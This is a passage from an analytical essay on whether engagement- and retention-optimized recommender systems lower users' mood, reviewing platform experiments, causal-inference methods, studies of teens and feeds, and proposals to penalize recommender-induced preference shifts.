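Engineers have tried several other proxies for long-term use. At Kuaishou, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) gives weight to lasting ties between users and creators. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) trains Pinterest's ranking on whether people return to content they have already seen, and *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) adds predictions of long-term value to video ranking in the shopping app Taobao. *ConAlign* (2026), also at Kuaishou, is designed to recover interests that biased training data had suppressed. *RecoMind* (2025) uses reinforcement learning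 on a video platform, but only within a session.

| Deployment | What it aims to increase | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, user–creator ties | Long-run interaction with creators | Weekly retention +0.021% |
| Pinterest, revisits | Returns to content already seen | Active users about +0.1% |
| Taobao | Predicted long-term value | Three-day retention measure +0.21% |
| Kuaishou, suppressed interests | Less biased recommendations | Daily active users +0.069% |
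| RecoMind | Engagement later in the same session | Watches of at least 10 seconds +15.81% |

The retention gains are tiny compared with RecoMind's gain within a session. The comparison is loose because the platforms and measures differ, but it suggests that keeping people watching is much easier than bringing them back. According to *ConAlign*, most algorithmic changes in mature systems have negligible or even negative effects on long-term engagement. RecoMind's test is also informative because it compared the policy with a greedy one that looked only one step ahead.

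### Whether these systems record mood

The engineers do not list mood among the inputs to YouTube's 2018 system, Kuaishou's return-time policy or Pinterest's rewards, but it can still affect the behavior these systems record. Kuaishou's state covers the last 18 videos and the user's reactions to them, so it would include a run of grief videos that Dana watched to the end, but not her reason for watching them.

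YouTube Shorts comes closer to recording how a user feels. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, note that a long watch can reflect either enjoyment or just passive consumption. For each video separately, their model estimates three hidden quantities: how much the user will consume, how likely the user is to react, and whether the reaction will be positive or negative. The ranking uses the estimates of consumption and of whether the reaction will be positive or negative. In a 14-day test, the platform's main measure of viewer enjoyment rose by 2.67%.

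"Valence" here means a user's positive or negative reaction to a particular video, so Dana can have a positive reaction to a funny clip while feeling low. The model also sets aside the part of her watch time that it can predict from the video's length, the session and her general habits. This might remove some of the effect of a low mood if it made her watch everything for longer, but if it made her linger only on sad videos, the effect would still look like a preference.

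Meta instead asks people how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues collected 63,708 answers to this question for *Retentive Relevance*. The answers predicted next-day retention better than engagement signals did, and better than asking whether the video was worth the person's time. Meta now uses a model that predicts these answers in its ranking. Someone who dreads another evening of scrolling but expects to do it anyway could truthfully answer "very likely".

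*Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long-Term Optimization* applies the peak–end rule to Facebook Reels. The rule holds that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. A model trained on these moments raised daily active users and the number of sessions. The model predicts whether people return, but it doesn't predict how they felt during the session.

Some recommenders do record mood. Hasan and Bunescu describe Flow Moods, a feature of the music service Deezer that builds playlists around one of six moods the listener selects. If Dana picks a mood, Deezer can use her own statement, but her choice may reflect what she wants to hear more than how she feels.

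### When a low mood would pay

Suppose Dana watches for *w* minutes per session and returns after each session with probability *r*. If she doesn't return, she has left for good. Her expected total watch time is

w + rw + r²w + … = w/(1 − r)

With 30 minutes per session and *r* = 0.90, the total is 300 minutes. If a low mood lengthens her sessions to 36 minutes and leaves *r* unchanged, the total rises to 360. But if it also lowers *r* to 0.87, the total falls to about 277, even though each session is longer.

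The break-even value of *r* is 0.88. At that value, the low mood adds 6 minutes to the present session but lowers the chance of another 300 minutes later by two percentage points, an expected loss of 6 minutes. The break-even value is the same whether the low mood lasts for one session or all of them, because the duration affects only the size of the gain or loss.

A smaller drop in *r* cancels the gain when the user is more loyal. If Dana's usual *r* is 0.99, her expected total is 3,000 minutes, and a drop of only 0.2 percentage points cancels the gain from 6 extra minutes.

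Training with a discount factor γ changes the total to w/(1 − γr), which gives less weight to losing her:

| γ | Usual mood, 30 min, r = 0.90 | Low mood, 36 min, r = 0.90 | Low mood, 36 min, r = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 0.95 | 206.9 | 248.3 | 207.5 |
| 1 | 300.0 | 360.0 | 276.9 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, the low mood in the last column comes out slightly ahead, although the platform would lose 23 minutes in the long run. Kuaishou uses the same discount factor, but its reward depends mainly on how soon people return, so the table doesn't describe its policy. The table does show that a horizon of many sessions can still be too short to count the full loss from driving someone away.

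The calculation leaves out any watch time that the policy gives up to lower Dana's mood in the first place.

### Whether low mood brings people back

Low mood could plausibly make Dana open the app more often, because she wants a distraction, or less often, because she has lost interest in it along with everything else. To find out, researchers would need to measure people's mood and then record when they return. The tests at Kuaishou and Pinterest measured return but not mood, so they offer only indirect evidence.

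*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that the median return was about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. Pinterest's engineers acknowledge that the data are observational, and keen users probably have longer sessions and return sooner anyway. The finding doesn't show that making a session longer brings the same person back sooner, so it doesn't show that a low mood speeds up return, even if a low mood lengthens sessions.

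Pinterest tested a penalty for quickly abandoned images, at first with a one-second threshold for everyone. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period, engagement and retention fell among people outside the core group of frequent users, a harm the early averages did not show. The engineers then lowered the threshold to half a second for these people, and in a month-long test the trends stayed positive for both groups.

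In the YouTube and Facebook tests that Sigerson and colleagues describe, low-quality content helped engagement at first and hurt it later. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) similarly reports that people who put up with content they don't want become less active and may leave. Changing how training treats signs of this tolerance raised next-day retention in an A/B test.

This is reasonable evidence that dissatisfaction drives people away, but a sad user isn't necessarily dissatisfied. Dana may feel worse after two hours of grief videos and still be glad she found them. Piccardi and colleagues made X users sadder and angrier without detectably changing their time on the site, but the effect on mood was short-lived, so we can infer little from it about a mood that lasts for days.

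### Protection or dependence

One view is that training for retention protects users, because unhappy people eventually leave and the policy loses their future viewing. The tests of low-quality content support this view. So does the arithmetic for loyal users, since a very small drop in their chance of returning loses more viewing than a much longer session adds.

On the other view, training for retention rewards dependence. Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of satisfaction, but people also return out of habit, loneliness or a wish to avoid their own thoughts. Someone who opens Kuaishou every hour because they are restless scores better on return time than someone who happily comes back each evening. If feeling worse makes people return sooner, a longer horizon strengthens the incentive to lower their mood instead of removing it.

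Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, warn that pushing consumption can lead to burnout, departure or addictive habits. In their model, breaks give a person's interest time to recover from heavy use. Visits decline at rate α without good recommendations, and β is the strength with which recommendations bring the person back. Breaks increase long-run visits if β is more than twice α, and the best share of visits to answer with a break is then 1 − 2α/β.

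If β is four times α, the system should suggest a break on half of all visits, and the person then visits a third more often. In the model, these visits include the ones that end in a suggested break, so the person sees a third fewer recommendations than before. A platform that rewards visits would choose these breaks, but one that rewards watch time probably would not.

On simulated users built from real film ratings, the learned breaks raised long-run engagement by about 6%. A fixed limit did almost as well, but a slightly stricter one made breaks harmful. Saig and Rosenfeld say further work is needed to establish how well the model fits reality. The model shows how a system optimized only for use could benefit from restraint. However, its hidden state is interest, which can be high in a person whose mood is low.

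The protective view is more convincing for the average user than for every user. Suppose low mood lowers *r* from 0.90 to 0.87 for 90% of users, raises it to 0.91 for the other 10%, and lengthens everyone's sessions to 36 minutes. Lowering everyone's mood would then reduce the average total from 300 minutes to about 289, but lowering the mood of only the 10% would raise it to 310. A personalized policy that could recognize these users from their records would therefore increase total minutes by treating them differently, and an average across all users would not reveal this.

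### What internal data could show

Even if a training objective rewards low mood, the deployed system may not have learned to produce it. Kuaishou's policy, for example, may have too little control over mood through its eight weights. The reported gains in retention don't show whether it lowers mood, because either a better feed or a more compulsive one could produce them.

A platform could measure whether low mood increases or decreases use by asking a random sample of users about their mood each day and matching the answers to session length and return. Comparing low days with good days would not be enough, because a user who loses her job, for example, also has more free time, which could lengthen her sessions and bring her back sooner whatever her mood. The platform would also have to reduce or spread out sad videos for some randomly chosen users and check whether mood, watch time and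 return changed together.

If the usual return rate is 90%, a test needs about 3,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of two percentage points. The 2025 revisit test at Pinterest had around 12 million per group, enough to detect an average change of about 0.03 points. The average would move by roughly that much if the return rate changed by two points for one user in 60. Platforms could therefore detect effects on return that outside researchers would almost certainly miss.

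Engineers could test whether training leads a recommender to lower users' mood when doing so increases return visits. They could run two versions of the same recommender, one with its usual long horizon and one that counts only immediate responses, and survey the mood of both groups. Lower mood under the long-horizon version would be a warning sign, but it could be a side effect. The evidence would be much stronger if the difference appeared mainly in people who return more because of low mood, and shrank when engineers retrained the system without rewarding return visits.

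## Telling mood decline caused by the feed from decline already under way

A platform can randomly change some people's feeds and compare their moods with those of people whose feeds it left alone. Most outside researchers have to study the feeds people already have, where a sad feed often goes with a low mood. The feed may be lowering people's moods, but someone who is becoming depressed may also linger on sad videos and so receive more of them. Her feed would then get sadder as her mood fell, even if the feed had no effect on her.

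### An effect that isn't there

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people for a month. At the start, 200 of them already have declining moods for reasons unrelated to their phones. These people linger on sad videos, so 60% of them end up with a sad feed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that the feed doesn't affect mood, so that by the end of the month half of those 200 and 5% of the others have a low mood, whatever their feeds showed.

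| At the start | People with a sad feed | Of these, low mood later | People with an ordinary feed | Of these, low mood later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already declining | 120 | 60 (50%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Not declining | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 36 (5%) |
| Everyone | 200 | 64 (32%) | 800 | 76 (9.5%) |

A researcher who had only the bottom row would find low mood more than three times as common among people with sad feeds.

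Comparing people who started with the same mood works only if the initial survey identifies everyone whose mood is already declining. If it misses half of them, they will be grouped with the people who seem fine. In that group, 24% of those with sad feeds would have a low mood a month later, compared with 7% of the rest. Dana would be easy to miss, because a survey the week before she lost her job would have shown nothing wrong.

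A simple comparison of feeds and moods could also hide real harm from sad feeds if people in a low mood look for cheerful videos, because their feeds would then become more cheerful as their mood got worse.

### Meta's study of teenagers and body image

Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal Meta study with this problem. According to the full article, carried by Deccan Chronicle, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled what those teenagers saw over three months.

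Posts counted as "eating disorder adjacent" if, for example, they judged people's body types or dealt with disordered eating. Such posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, and 3.3% of what the others saw. When other sensitive material is included, such as posts about risky behavior, cruelty and suffering, the totals were 27% and 13.6%.

Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction, since teenagers who felt bad about themselves might be seeking out the posts. Facebook had added a similar caveat to earlier internal slides about Instagram and mental health. The caveat is justified, because a gap of about the same size appears in the invented table, where the feed has no effect on mood. There, 46% of the people who end the month in a low mood had sad feeds, compared with 16% of everyone else. Teenagers in the survey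 reported how they felt *after using Instagram*, but they can't know how they would have felt without it.

Jenny Radesky, a pediatrics professor who reviewed the study for Reuters, said it supports the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed, not from searches. Her reading is plausible, but it describes a loop that works through a teenager's profile rather than her mood. A teenager can shape her feed just by lingering on posts, so seeking them out and being fed them may be the same process. The study doesn't show whether the posts then made teenagers feel worse.

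### When mood is both a cause and an effect

In real data, mood and viewing can affect each other many times. Dana's mood on Friday affects what she watches on Saturday. That may affect her mood on Sunday, which affects what she watches on Monday.

Suppose we want to know how all the videos she watched that week affected her mood the following weekend. Sunday's mood is a *confounder* for Monday's viewing, meaning that it affects both what she watches on Monday and her later mood. If we don't adjust for it, we will blame Monday's videos for a low mood that came before them. But Saturday's videos affected her later mood partly through Sunday's mood, so adjusting for it removes some of the effect we want to measure.

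This problem is called *time-varying confounding*. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* describes the same problem with antidepressants. Taking them early in pregnancy affects a woman's later symptoms, which affect whether she keeps taking them. *Contours of a causal feedback mechanism between adaptive personality and psychosocial function* notes that ordinary regression generally gives a biased answer in such cases.

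*Marginal structural models* deal with this by weighting people instead of holding their mood fixed. Researchers estimate how likely each person was to get the feed they got, given their earlier mood and viewing, and give more weight to people whose feed was unlikely. In the invented table, a declining person had a 40% chance of an ordinary feed, so each one who got it counts as 2.5 people. A person who was not declining had a 10% chance of a sad feed, so each one who got it counts as ten. After weighting, each feed has 200 declining people and 800 others, and 14% of the people on each feed end up in a low mood, so the false effect disappears. When a study covers several weeks, each person's weight is the product of their weekly weights.

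Inverse probability weighting assumes that researchers have measured everything important that affects both viewing and later mood, including events such as losing a job. It also requires that people in every kind of mood have a real chance of getting each kind of feed. If 98% of people in a low mood get a sad feed, each person in the other 2% counts as 50 people, and the result depends on a few unusual users. The effects of a profile loop are therefore harder to measure when the loop is strong.

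*The impact of school absence on mental health* applies these models to English children at ages 7, 11 and 14, accounting for earlier absences and earlier mental health problems. The studies of feeds and screens described below use simpler methods.

Platforms could make this distinction better than outside researchers could. A recommender can respond to Dana's mood only through what it records. If its choices include some randomness, a platform that kept those records and the ranking scores could calculate how likely each recommendation was. Weighting by those probabilities would remove the confounding from the choice of videos, even if nobody had measured her mood beforehand. Her mood could still confound the results by affecting when she opens the app and how long she stays.

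### Viewing records joined to mood surveys

Outside researchers can ask people to donate their viewing histories, but many decline. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), 430 of the 1,590 survey participants invited to donate their TikTok data signed up, and 203 of those then dropped out, leaving at most 14% of those invited. TikTok's files covered only the last 180 days. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) shows that researchers can infer watch time for most videos in such files and compare it with the video's length. The files contain no record of mood, so researchers also have to survey people over the same period. The people who feel worst may be the least willing to take part.

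In *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million screenshots from 145 adults over a year, taking one every five seconds while the phone was in use. Software rated how negative or positive and how calm or exciting each image was. Participants filled in questionnaires about depression and anxiety every two weeks.

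When a person's screen was more negative than usual for them, their next depression score tended to be higher. The relationship was weak. Each unit of negativity was associated with a 0.36-point increase on the 60-point depression scale, while individual scores typically differed from the model's predictions by almost 6 points. The relationship was stronger when the content was also calm, which fits quiet videos about grief better than angry arguments. Negative content did not predict anxiety on average, but anxiety tended to be higher after content that was both negative and calm or both positive and exciting.

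The relationship also varied widely between people. If its strength followed a bell curve, it would be reversed for about four people in ten. This variation could arise because sad content upsets some people and comforts others, but it could also arise because people differ in how their mood affects what they look at.

Kelly and colleagues describe negative content as predicting later *increases* in depressive symptoms. But their model doesn't adjust for the previous depression score, so it predicts the level of the next score rather than the change. Someone in the middle of a bad month would have both negative content on their screen and a high score. The questionnaire also asked about the previous week or two, so some of the content appeared at the same time as the symptoms. Phones also show much more than feeds, and a message from Dana's former employer would be on her screen too. Kelly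 and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish causality.

The browsing studies by Kelly and Sharot adjusted for earlier mood, because participants rated their mood just before and after each session. Among people who started in a similar mood, those who visited more negative pages felt slightly worse afterwards, with coefficients of about −0.04 in one study and −0.09 in the other. A decline that began days earlier would mostly show up in the first rating. However, someone who had just received bad news might look up related pages and keep feeling worse regardless of what the pages contained. The second rating came right after browsing, so these results don't show a lasting effect.

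In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied 79 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behavior for 28 days to test whether software could predict from screenshots when such thoughts would occur. Accurate predictions could help clinicians, but they would not be evidence that the content on the screen caused a person's distress, because it might only reflect that distress.

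Some larger studies infer mood from what people write. In *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News*, Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared 81,345 Bluesky users who had engaged with a news feed with 83,711 matched users who had not. Afterwards, the news users' posts showed more signs of depression, stress and anxiety, but fewer signs of loneliness. The paper's title calls these causal effects, but matching can balance only what the records contain. Someone who starts following the news because she is afraid of losing her job may look the same in those records as someone who isn't worried. The software used to detect distress was trained on Reddit posts, and a person who starts discussing wars and layoffs may use words like those in distressed posts without feeling worse. The news feed showed the newest posts first, so the study doesn't test ranking by engagement.

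### Comparing people with their own average

Within-person lag models separate each person's usual level from temporary changes. They then test whether someone who is above their usual level on one measure tends to be above it on another at the next survey, after allowing for how long such changes last. Stable differences between people, such as temperament, therefore can't produce the result. Two recent studies of children used this method and reached different conclusions.

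In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 11,876 US children four times, a year apart, starting at age 9 or 10. In the later years, children who spent more time than usual on social media tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later, with standardized coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09. Depressive symptoms did not predict later time on social media.

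Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms*, followed 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester over three yearly surveys, starting when they were about 12 and a half. Pupils who generally spent more time on social media tended to have more symptoms of anxiety and depression. But a temporary rise in a pupil's social media use did not predict a later rise in symptoms, nor did a temporary rise in symptoms predict a later rise in use.

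The two studies disagree partly about how large an effect has to be to matter. Nagata and colleagues call their coefficients "medium" because they are typical of published studies of this kind. Cheng and colleagues cite a guideline that coefficients below 0.10 are probably not meaningful, and by that standard neither study found much of an effect. The children also differed in age, and caregivers rated the symptoms in the US study while the English pupils rated their own.

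Both studies measured time and not content, which is the more important limitation for the mood loop. Dana might spend two hours one weekend on grief videos instead of football. Her total time would be the same, so the finding that symptoms don't predict later use isn't evidence against the link from mood to dwelling. Surveys a year apart would also miss changes that come and go within weeks. Subtracting someone's average doesn't remove the effects of events such as a change of school, which may lead a child to spend more time online one year and feel worse the next.

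### Using changes unrelated to mood

A more convincing test needs people's feeds to change for reasons unrelated to their mood. For example, a platform might launch a new ranking in one country a month before another. If average mood during that month improved by 0.05 SD in the first country and 0.03 SD in the second, the estimated effect would be 0.02 SD. This assumes that mood would otherwise have changed equally in both countries, which might not be true if one held an election that month.

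An outage is also unrelated to any one user's mood. But it usually lasts only hours and, like the experiments in which people gave up Facebook, it can't isolate the effect of the ranking. To use an outage or an unannounced ranking change, researchers need mood surveys already running when it happens.

Comparing places can also reduce reverse causation, because one teenager's depression hardly changes the average social media use of a whole municipality. *The effect of municipality-level social media use on youth mental health* studies differences in social media use between Norwegian municipalities and adjusts for young people's earlier symptoms. Still, places where young people use social media more may differ in other ways that affect their mood.

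Researchers could randomly choose which users to ask to reset their feeds. Some of those asked won't do it, and those who do may be more worried about their feeds than those who don't. To avoid reintroducing confounding, researchers have to compare everyone they asked with everyone they didn't, whether or not those people reset their feeds.

In an *encouragement design*, researchers send a randomly chosen group a message suggesting a feed reset and leave the choice to them. Suppose 40% of this group reset their feeds, compared with 10% of the others, and their average mood is 0.03 SD better. The message caused an extra 30% of the group to reset, so the estimated effect on those people is 0.03/0.30, or 0.1 SD. This assumes that the message affects mood only through the reset and doesn't discourage anyone from resetting. A message warning that feeds can make people sad might affect their survey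 answers directly, so a neutral message about refreshing recommendations would be safer. The estimate doesn't apply to people who would reset without the message or wouldn't reset even with it.

### A one-week change that lasted for two months

Randomization makes the groups similar at the start, but it doesn't stop the recommender from learning during the trial. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports an experiment from the spring of 2022 in which a Chinese short-video platform tried to get people to go to bed. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received one of the videos.

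The paper compares 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not. During the campaign, the eligible users spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time overall. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Their feeds also stayed different over those eight weeks. The share of gaming videos in their recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share of book videos was 2.4% lower. Subjects that often appeared in the same feeds as celebrity videos tended to gain the most. The paper's explanation is that the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, and that their reactions to the reminders changed what the recommender showed them.

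This is a reasonable explanation, but the researchers inferred it from the feeds and did not observe the recommender's updates. People may have got used to staying up later, and late-night viewers may prefer games to books. In that case the users' behavior changed first and the feed changed in response.

The paper also treats the boost as an encouragement. About 18.5% of eligible users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Dividing the effect by this difference gives a 93% increase in late-night use for people who received a reminder because of the boost. But that percentage is relative to the average user's late-night use, and about a third of users never opened the app late at night that week. The people the boost reached were probably already heavier late-night users, so the increase relative to their own usual use would be smaller.

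The researchers didn't measure mood, but the same problem could affect a trial that does. Suppose Dana's feed contains fewer sad videos for a week. She has fewer chances to linger on them, so her profile changes, and her feed may stay less sad after the trial. If her mood is still better a month later, we can't conclude that one week of different videos had a month-long effect, because her feed may have been different for the whole month. A trial that switches people back and forth between two feeds would also underestimate the effect, because the ordinary feed would still be partly altered. Altering the feed with a browser extension doesn't avoid this, because the platform still records how people respond to what they see.

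The control group can change too, since recommenders learn from all their users together. If a quarter of a 0.10 SD effect spread to the control group, the measured effect would be only 0.075 SD. The paper argues that such spillovers were limited in the sleep experiment because only 10% of the platform's users were eligible for the boost. Spillovers would be a greater concern in a trial that changed the feeds of half the users.

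A platform could save each user's profile before the trial and restore it at every switch, or train a separate copy of the recommender for each group. Outside researchers can't do either, but they can keep recording feeds for several weeks after the trial to see whether the feeds return to normal.

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

In September 2022, the coroner at the inquest into Molly Russell's death, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found it likely that the material had harmed her mental health and contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

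In his view, she was already depressed and what she saw online made things worse, so he didn't have to choose between a decline already under way and harm from the material. He concluded this on the balance of probabilities, from detailed evidence about one girl's life.

A population study estimates how people's mood would differ on average if their feeds were different, so it can't establish what happened to Molly. Nor can we use the inquest to estimate how often similar feeds harm other teenagers. An average effect close to zero would not contradict the coroner because, as with the feed experiments, it could hide serious harm to a few people.

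### Data that researchers can request in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, including serious harm to mental well-being, or assess what platforms do about them. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. A national regulator decides whether to approve each request.

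The detailed rules have applied since October 29, 2025. The data that researchers can request include individual users' histories of exposure to content and engagement, the data platforms use to personalize recommendations, and A/B test results. Exposure histories could reduce the need for data donations. Personalization data might help researchers estimate how likely each recommendation was, and A/B tests could provide random changes to the feed.

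These records don't show how users felt, so researchers would have to survey people and link the answers to their viewing, most simply with their consent. Article 40 also covers only data a platform has, and doesn't require it to run new experiments. A platform may not know how much sad content it has shown someone. In Meta's study, its existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts its researchers found by hand. Researchers who obtained Dana's full viewing history might have to work out for themselves which videos were sad.

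## Penalizing induced shifts

Studies of existing feeds can measure harm only after it has happened. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that, before deploying a new recommender, a platform estimate how it would change users and then train it to avoid unwanted changes. Their method deals with changes in preferences, and they tested it only on simulated users. A penalty for lowering people's mood would need most of the same parts.

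### Learning how preferences move

The method starts from ordinary logs, which record the lists of items a recommender showed (called *slates*) and what each user chose from them. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at step *t* as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the chosen item as another list, xₜ. They multiply the lists entry by entry and add the results to get xₜ·uₜ, the item's value to the user at that moment, which they treat as engagement.

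Logs don't contain preferences, so a neural network has to infer them. It uses a user's history to estimate how likely each possible set of preferences is at the next step. A fixed formula, the *choice model*, turns these estimates into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match the choices in the logs.

The researchers have to assume the choice model, because choices alone don't determine preferences. If Dana picks a grief video, she may strongly prefer it or may be choosing almost at random. Even so, they assume less than earlier simulations did, which also fixed how preferences change.

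To test a new policy, a program uses the policy to pick a slate, draws one of Dana's likely choices from the network's prediction, and adds that choice to her history. It repeats this for the next step, and so on. Many such runs show the range of paths her preferences could take.

Earlier recommenders may already have changed existing users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, and a third to predict how those preferences would have developed under another policy. A platform could use these networks to estimate what Dana's tastes would be now if she had seen a different feed since she joined.

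### Safe shifts and the training objective

A forecast of how Dana's tastes will change isn't enough to judge whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few paths of change they are willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and penalize departures from them rather than trying to define bad changes. No list of safe shifts is complete, so they accept that this will penalize some harmless policies.

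One of their baselines is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as suspect. They call this "very crude", since people's tastes also change for good reasons. The other is the path preferences would take under random recommendations. Ideally, they would use the path of someone who could take in all the available content and choose freely. A random feed only approximates this, but it removes the recommender's control over what the person sees.

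They measure a departure by how much it changes the value of what the user chooses. Compared with the initial preferences u₀, the departure is xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·u₀, which is large when Dana now values an item that she would not have valued at the start. If nₜ stands for her preferences after the same time with a random feed, the policy is trained to maximize the expected sum over all steps of

xₜ·uₜ + ν₁(xₜ·u₀) + ν₂(xₜ·nₜ)

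The first term is engagement. The second is the value of the same item under Dana's initial preferences, and the third is its value under the preferences she would have had with a random feed. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ (nu) set how much the second and third terms count.

The formula has no minus sign, but it is equivalent to a penalty. Subtracting w₁ times the first departure and w₂ times the second from engagement leaves

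(1 − w₁ − w₂)(xₜ·uₜ) + w₁(xₜ·u₀) + w₂(xₜ·nₜ)

If w₁ and w₂ add up to less than 1, dividing by 1 − w₁ − w₂ gives the objective above. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight in their experiments, which corresponds to penalties of one third each. (One of their printed algorithms adds the departure to the reward. That would encourage change, so it is presumably a misprint.)

Suppose Dana joined long before her bad week, and the two videos below have these invented values for her:

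| | Value now | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief video | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Cooking clip | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

A policy that looks only at current engagement shows the grief video, while the penalized objective favors the cooking clip.

### Results on simulated users

In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle, and an item's value depends on the angle between it and the user's preferences. Users started near 130°. They chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80°, and most consistently near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. Carroll and colleagues built in these two attractors to give the recommender an incentive to manipulate users. Following a rule adapted from an economic theory, users gradually adopted preferences they expected the coming feed to satisfy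 more easily.

The logs consisted of 10,000 histories of ten steps each. In the first experiments, however, the researchers used the true rules of the simulation for both training and scoring, so that errors in the learned model could not affect the results. They compared reinforcement learning, with a discount factor of 0.99, with myopic training:

| Value judged by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalized myopic | Penalized reinforcement learning |
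|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized reinforcement learning got the most engagement by drawing users' preferences into one region of the circle. What users ended up choosing had about zero value under their initial preferences. With the penalty, their preferences stayed much closer to both baselines.

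Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few platforms would agree, given that YouTube's engineers reported a 0.85% gain in viewing time as a success. Compared with the myopic policy, the loss was only about 8%, and a lower penalty weight would probably reduce it.

The penalized policies were trained to maximize the sum, so its rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked. But the simulation has no separate measure of whether users were better off. And because the attractors were built in, we can't use the results to estimate how often real recommenders shift people's preferences.

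### Results with a learned user model

A real platform would not know the true rules, so Carroll and colleagues also trained policies entirely on users simulated by the learned model. They then scored these policies twice, once with the true preferences and once with the model's estimates:

| Value judged by | Unpenalized, true | Unpenalized, estimated | Penalized, true | Penalized, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
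| Current preferences | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Random-feed preferences | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty still worked, and the estimates ranked the two policies correctly, so a platform that compared them would have picked the right one. But the model's estimate for the unpenalized policy was more than twice the true sum. A platform that approved any policy with an estimated sum above 5 would have approved both. The error may have been larger for the unpenalized policy because it moved users into states that were rare in the logs.

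The logs also contained much more evidence about what a random feed would do than most platform logs, which come from feeds ranked by engagement. Half of the histories came from a recommender that picked slates at random from a fixed set, and the other half from one that showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time.

The learned model also had the correct choice model. In a separate test with a moderately wrong choice model, its preference estimates remained nearly as good, but they got worse as the error grew. Its predictions of users' choices also got worse, so a platform could detect some of these errors in its own logs.

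### Penalizing items instead of shifts

A platform could avoid forecasting altogether by penalizing risky videos directly. RankAid, the method by Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues, does this with the formula

score = relevance − α(v × risk) + β(v × comfort)

where *v* is the user's vulnerability and α and β are weights, both set by hand at 0.2 in the main test. (Scores below zero count as zero.) Suppose Dana's vulnerability is 0.5. A funeral video with a relevance of 0.9, a risk of 0.8 and a comfort value of 0.2 scores 0.84. A comedy clip with a relevance of 0.8, a risk of 0.05 and a comfort value of 0.85 scores 0.88, so it moves ahead.

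This penalty is the same whether or not the funeral video would lower Dana's mood. It also misses harm from a long run of videos that are each harmless on their own, which is Firullo's worry about the diet videos in her feed.

A penalty on harm can even have no effect at all. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a recommender that never shows harmful content, though users who reject its suggestions may find such content elsewhere. The recommender maximizes

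P(click) − λP(harm)

where λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. If a fixed share *h* of what users find for themselves is harmful, then P(harm) = h(1 − P(click)), and the objective becomes

(1 + λh)P(click) − λh

This is largest when P(click) is largest, whatever the value of λ. The penalized recommender should therefore show the items people are most likely to click on, just as an unpenalized one would.

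The conclusion changes if recommendations affect what people look for. Videos about grief may keep Dana on the platform tonight but make her more likely to search for self-harm content next week, so *h* rises. Chee and colleagues found that policies that took such changes into account did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. Three of the six researchers worked at Meta, but the team tested the policies on simulated responses based on film ratings.

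### A measure of mood

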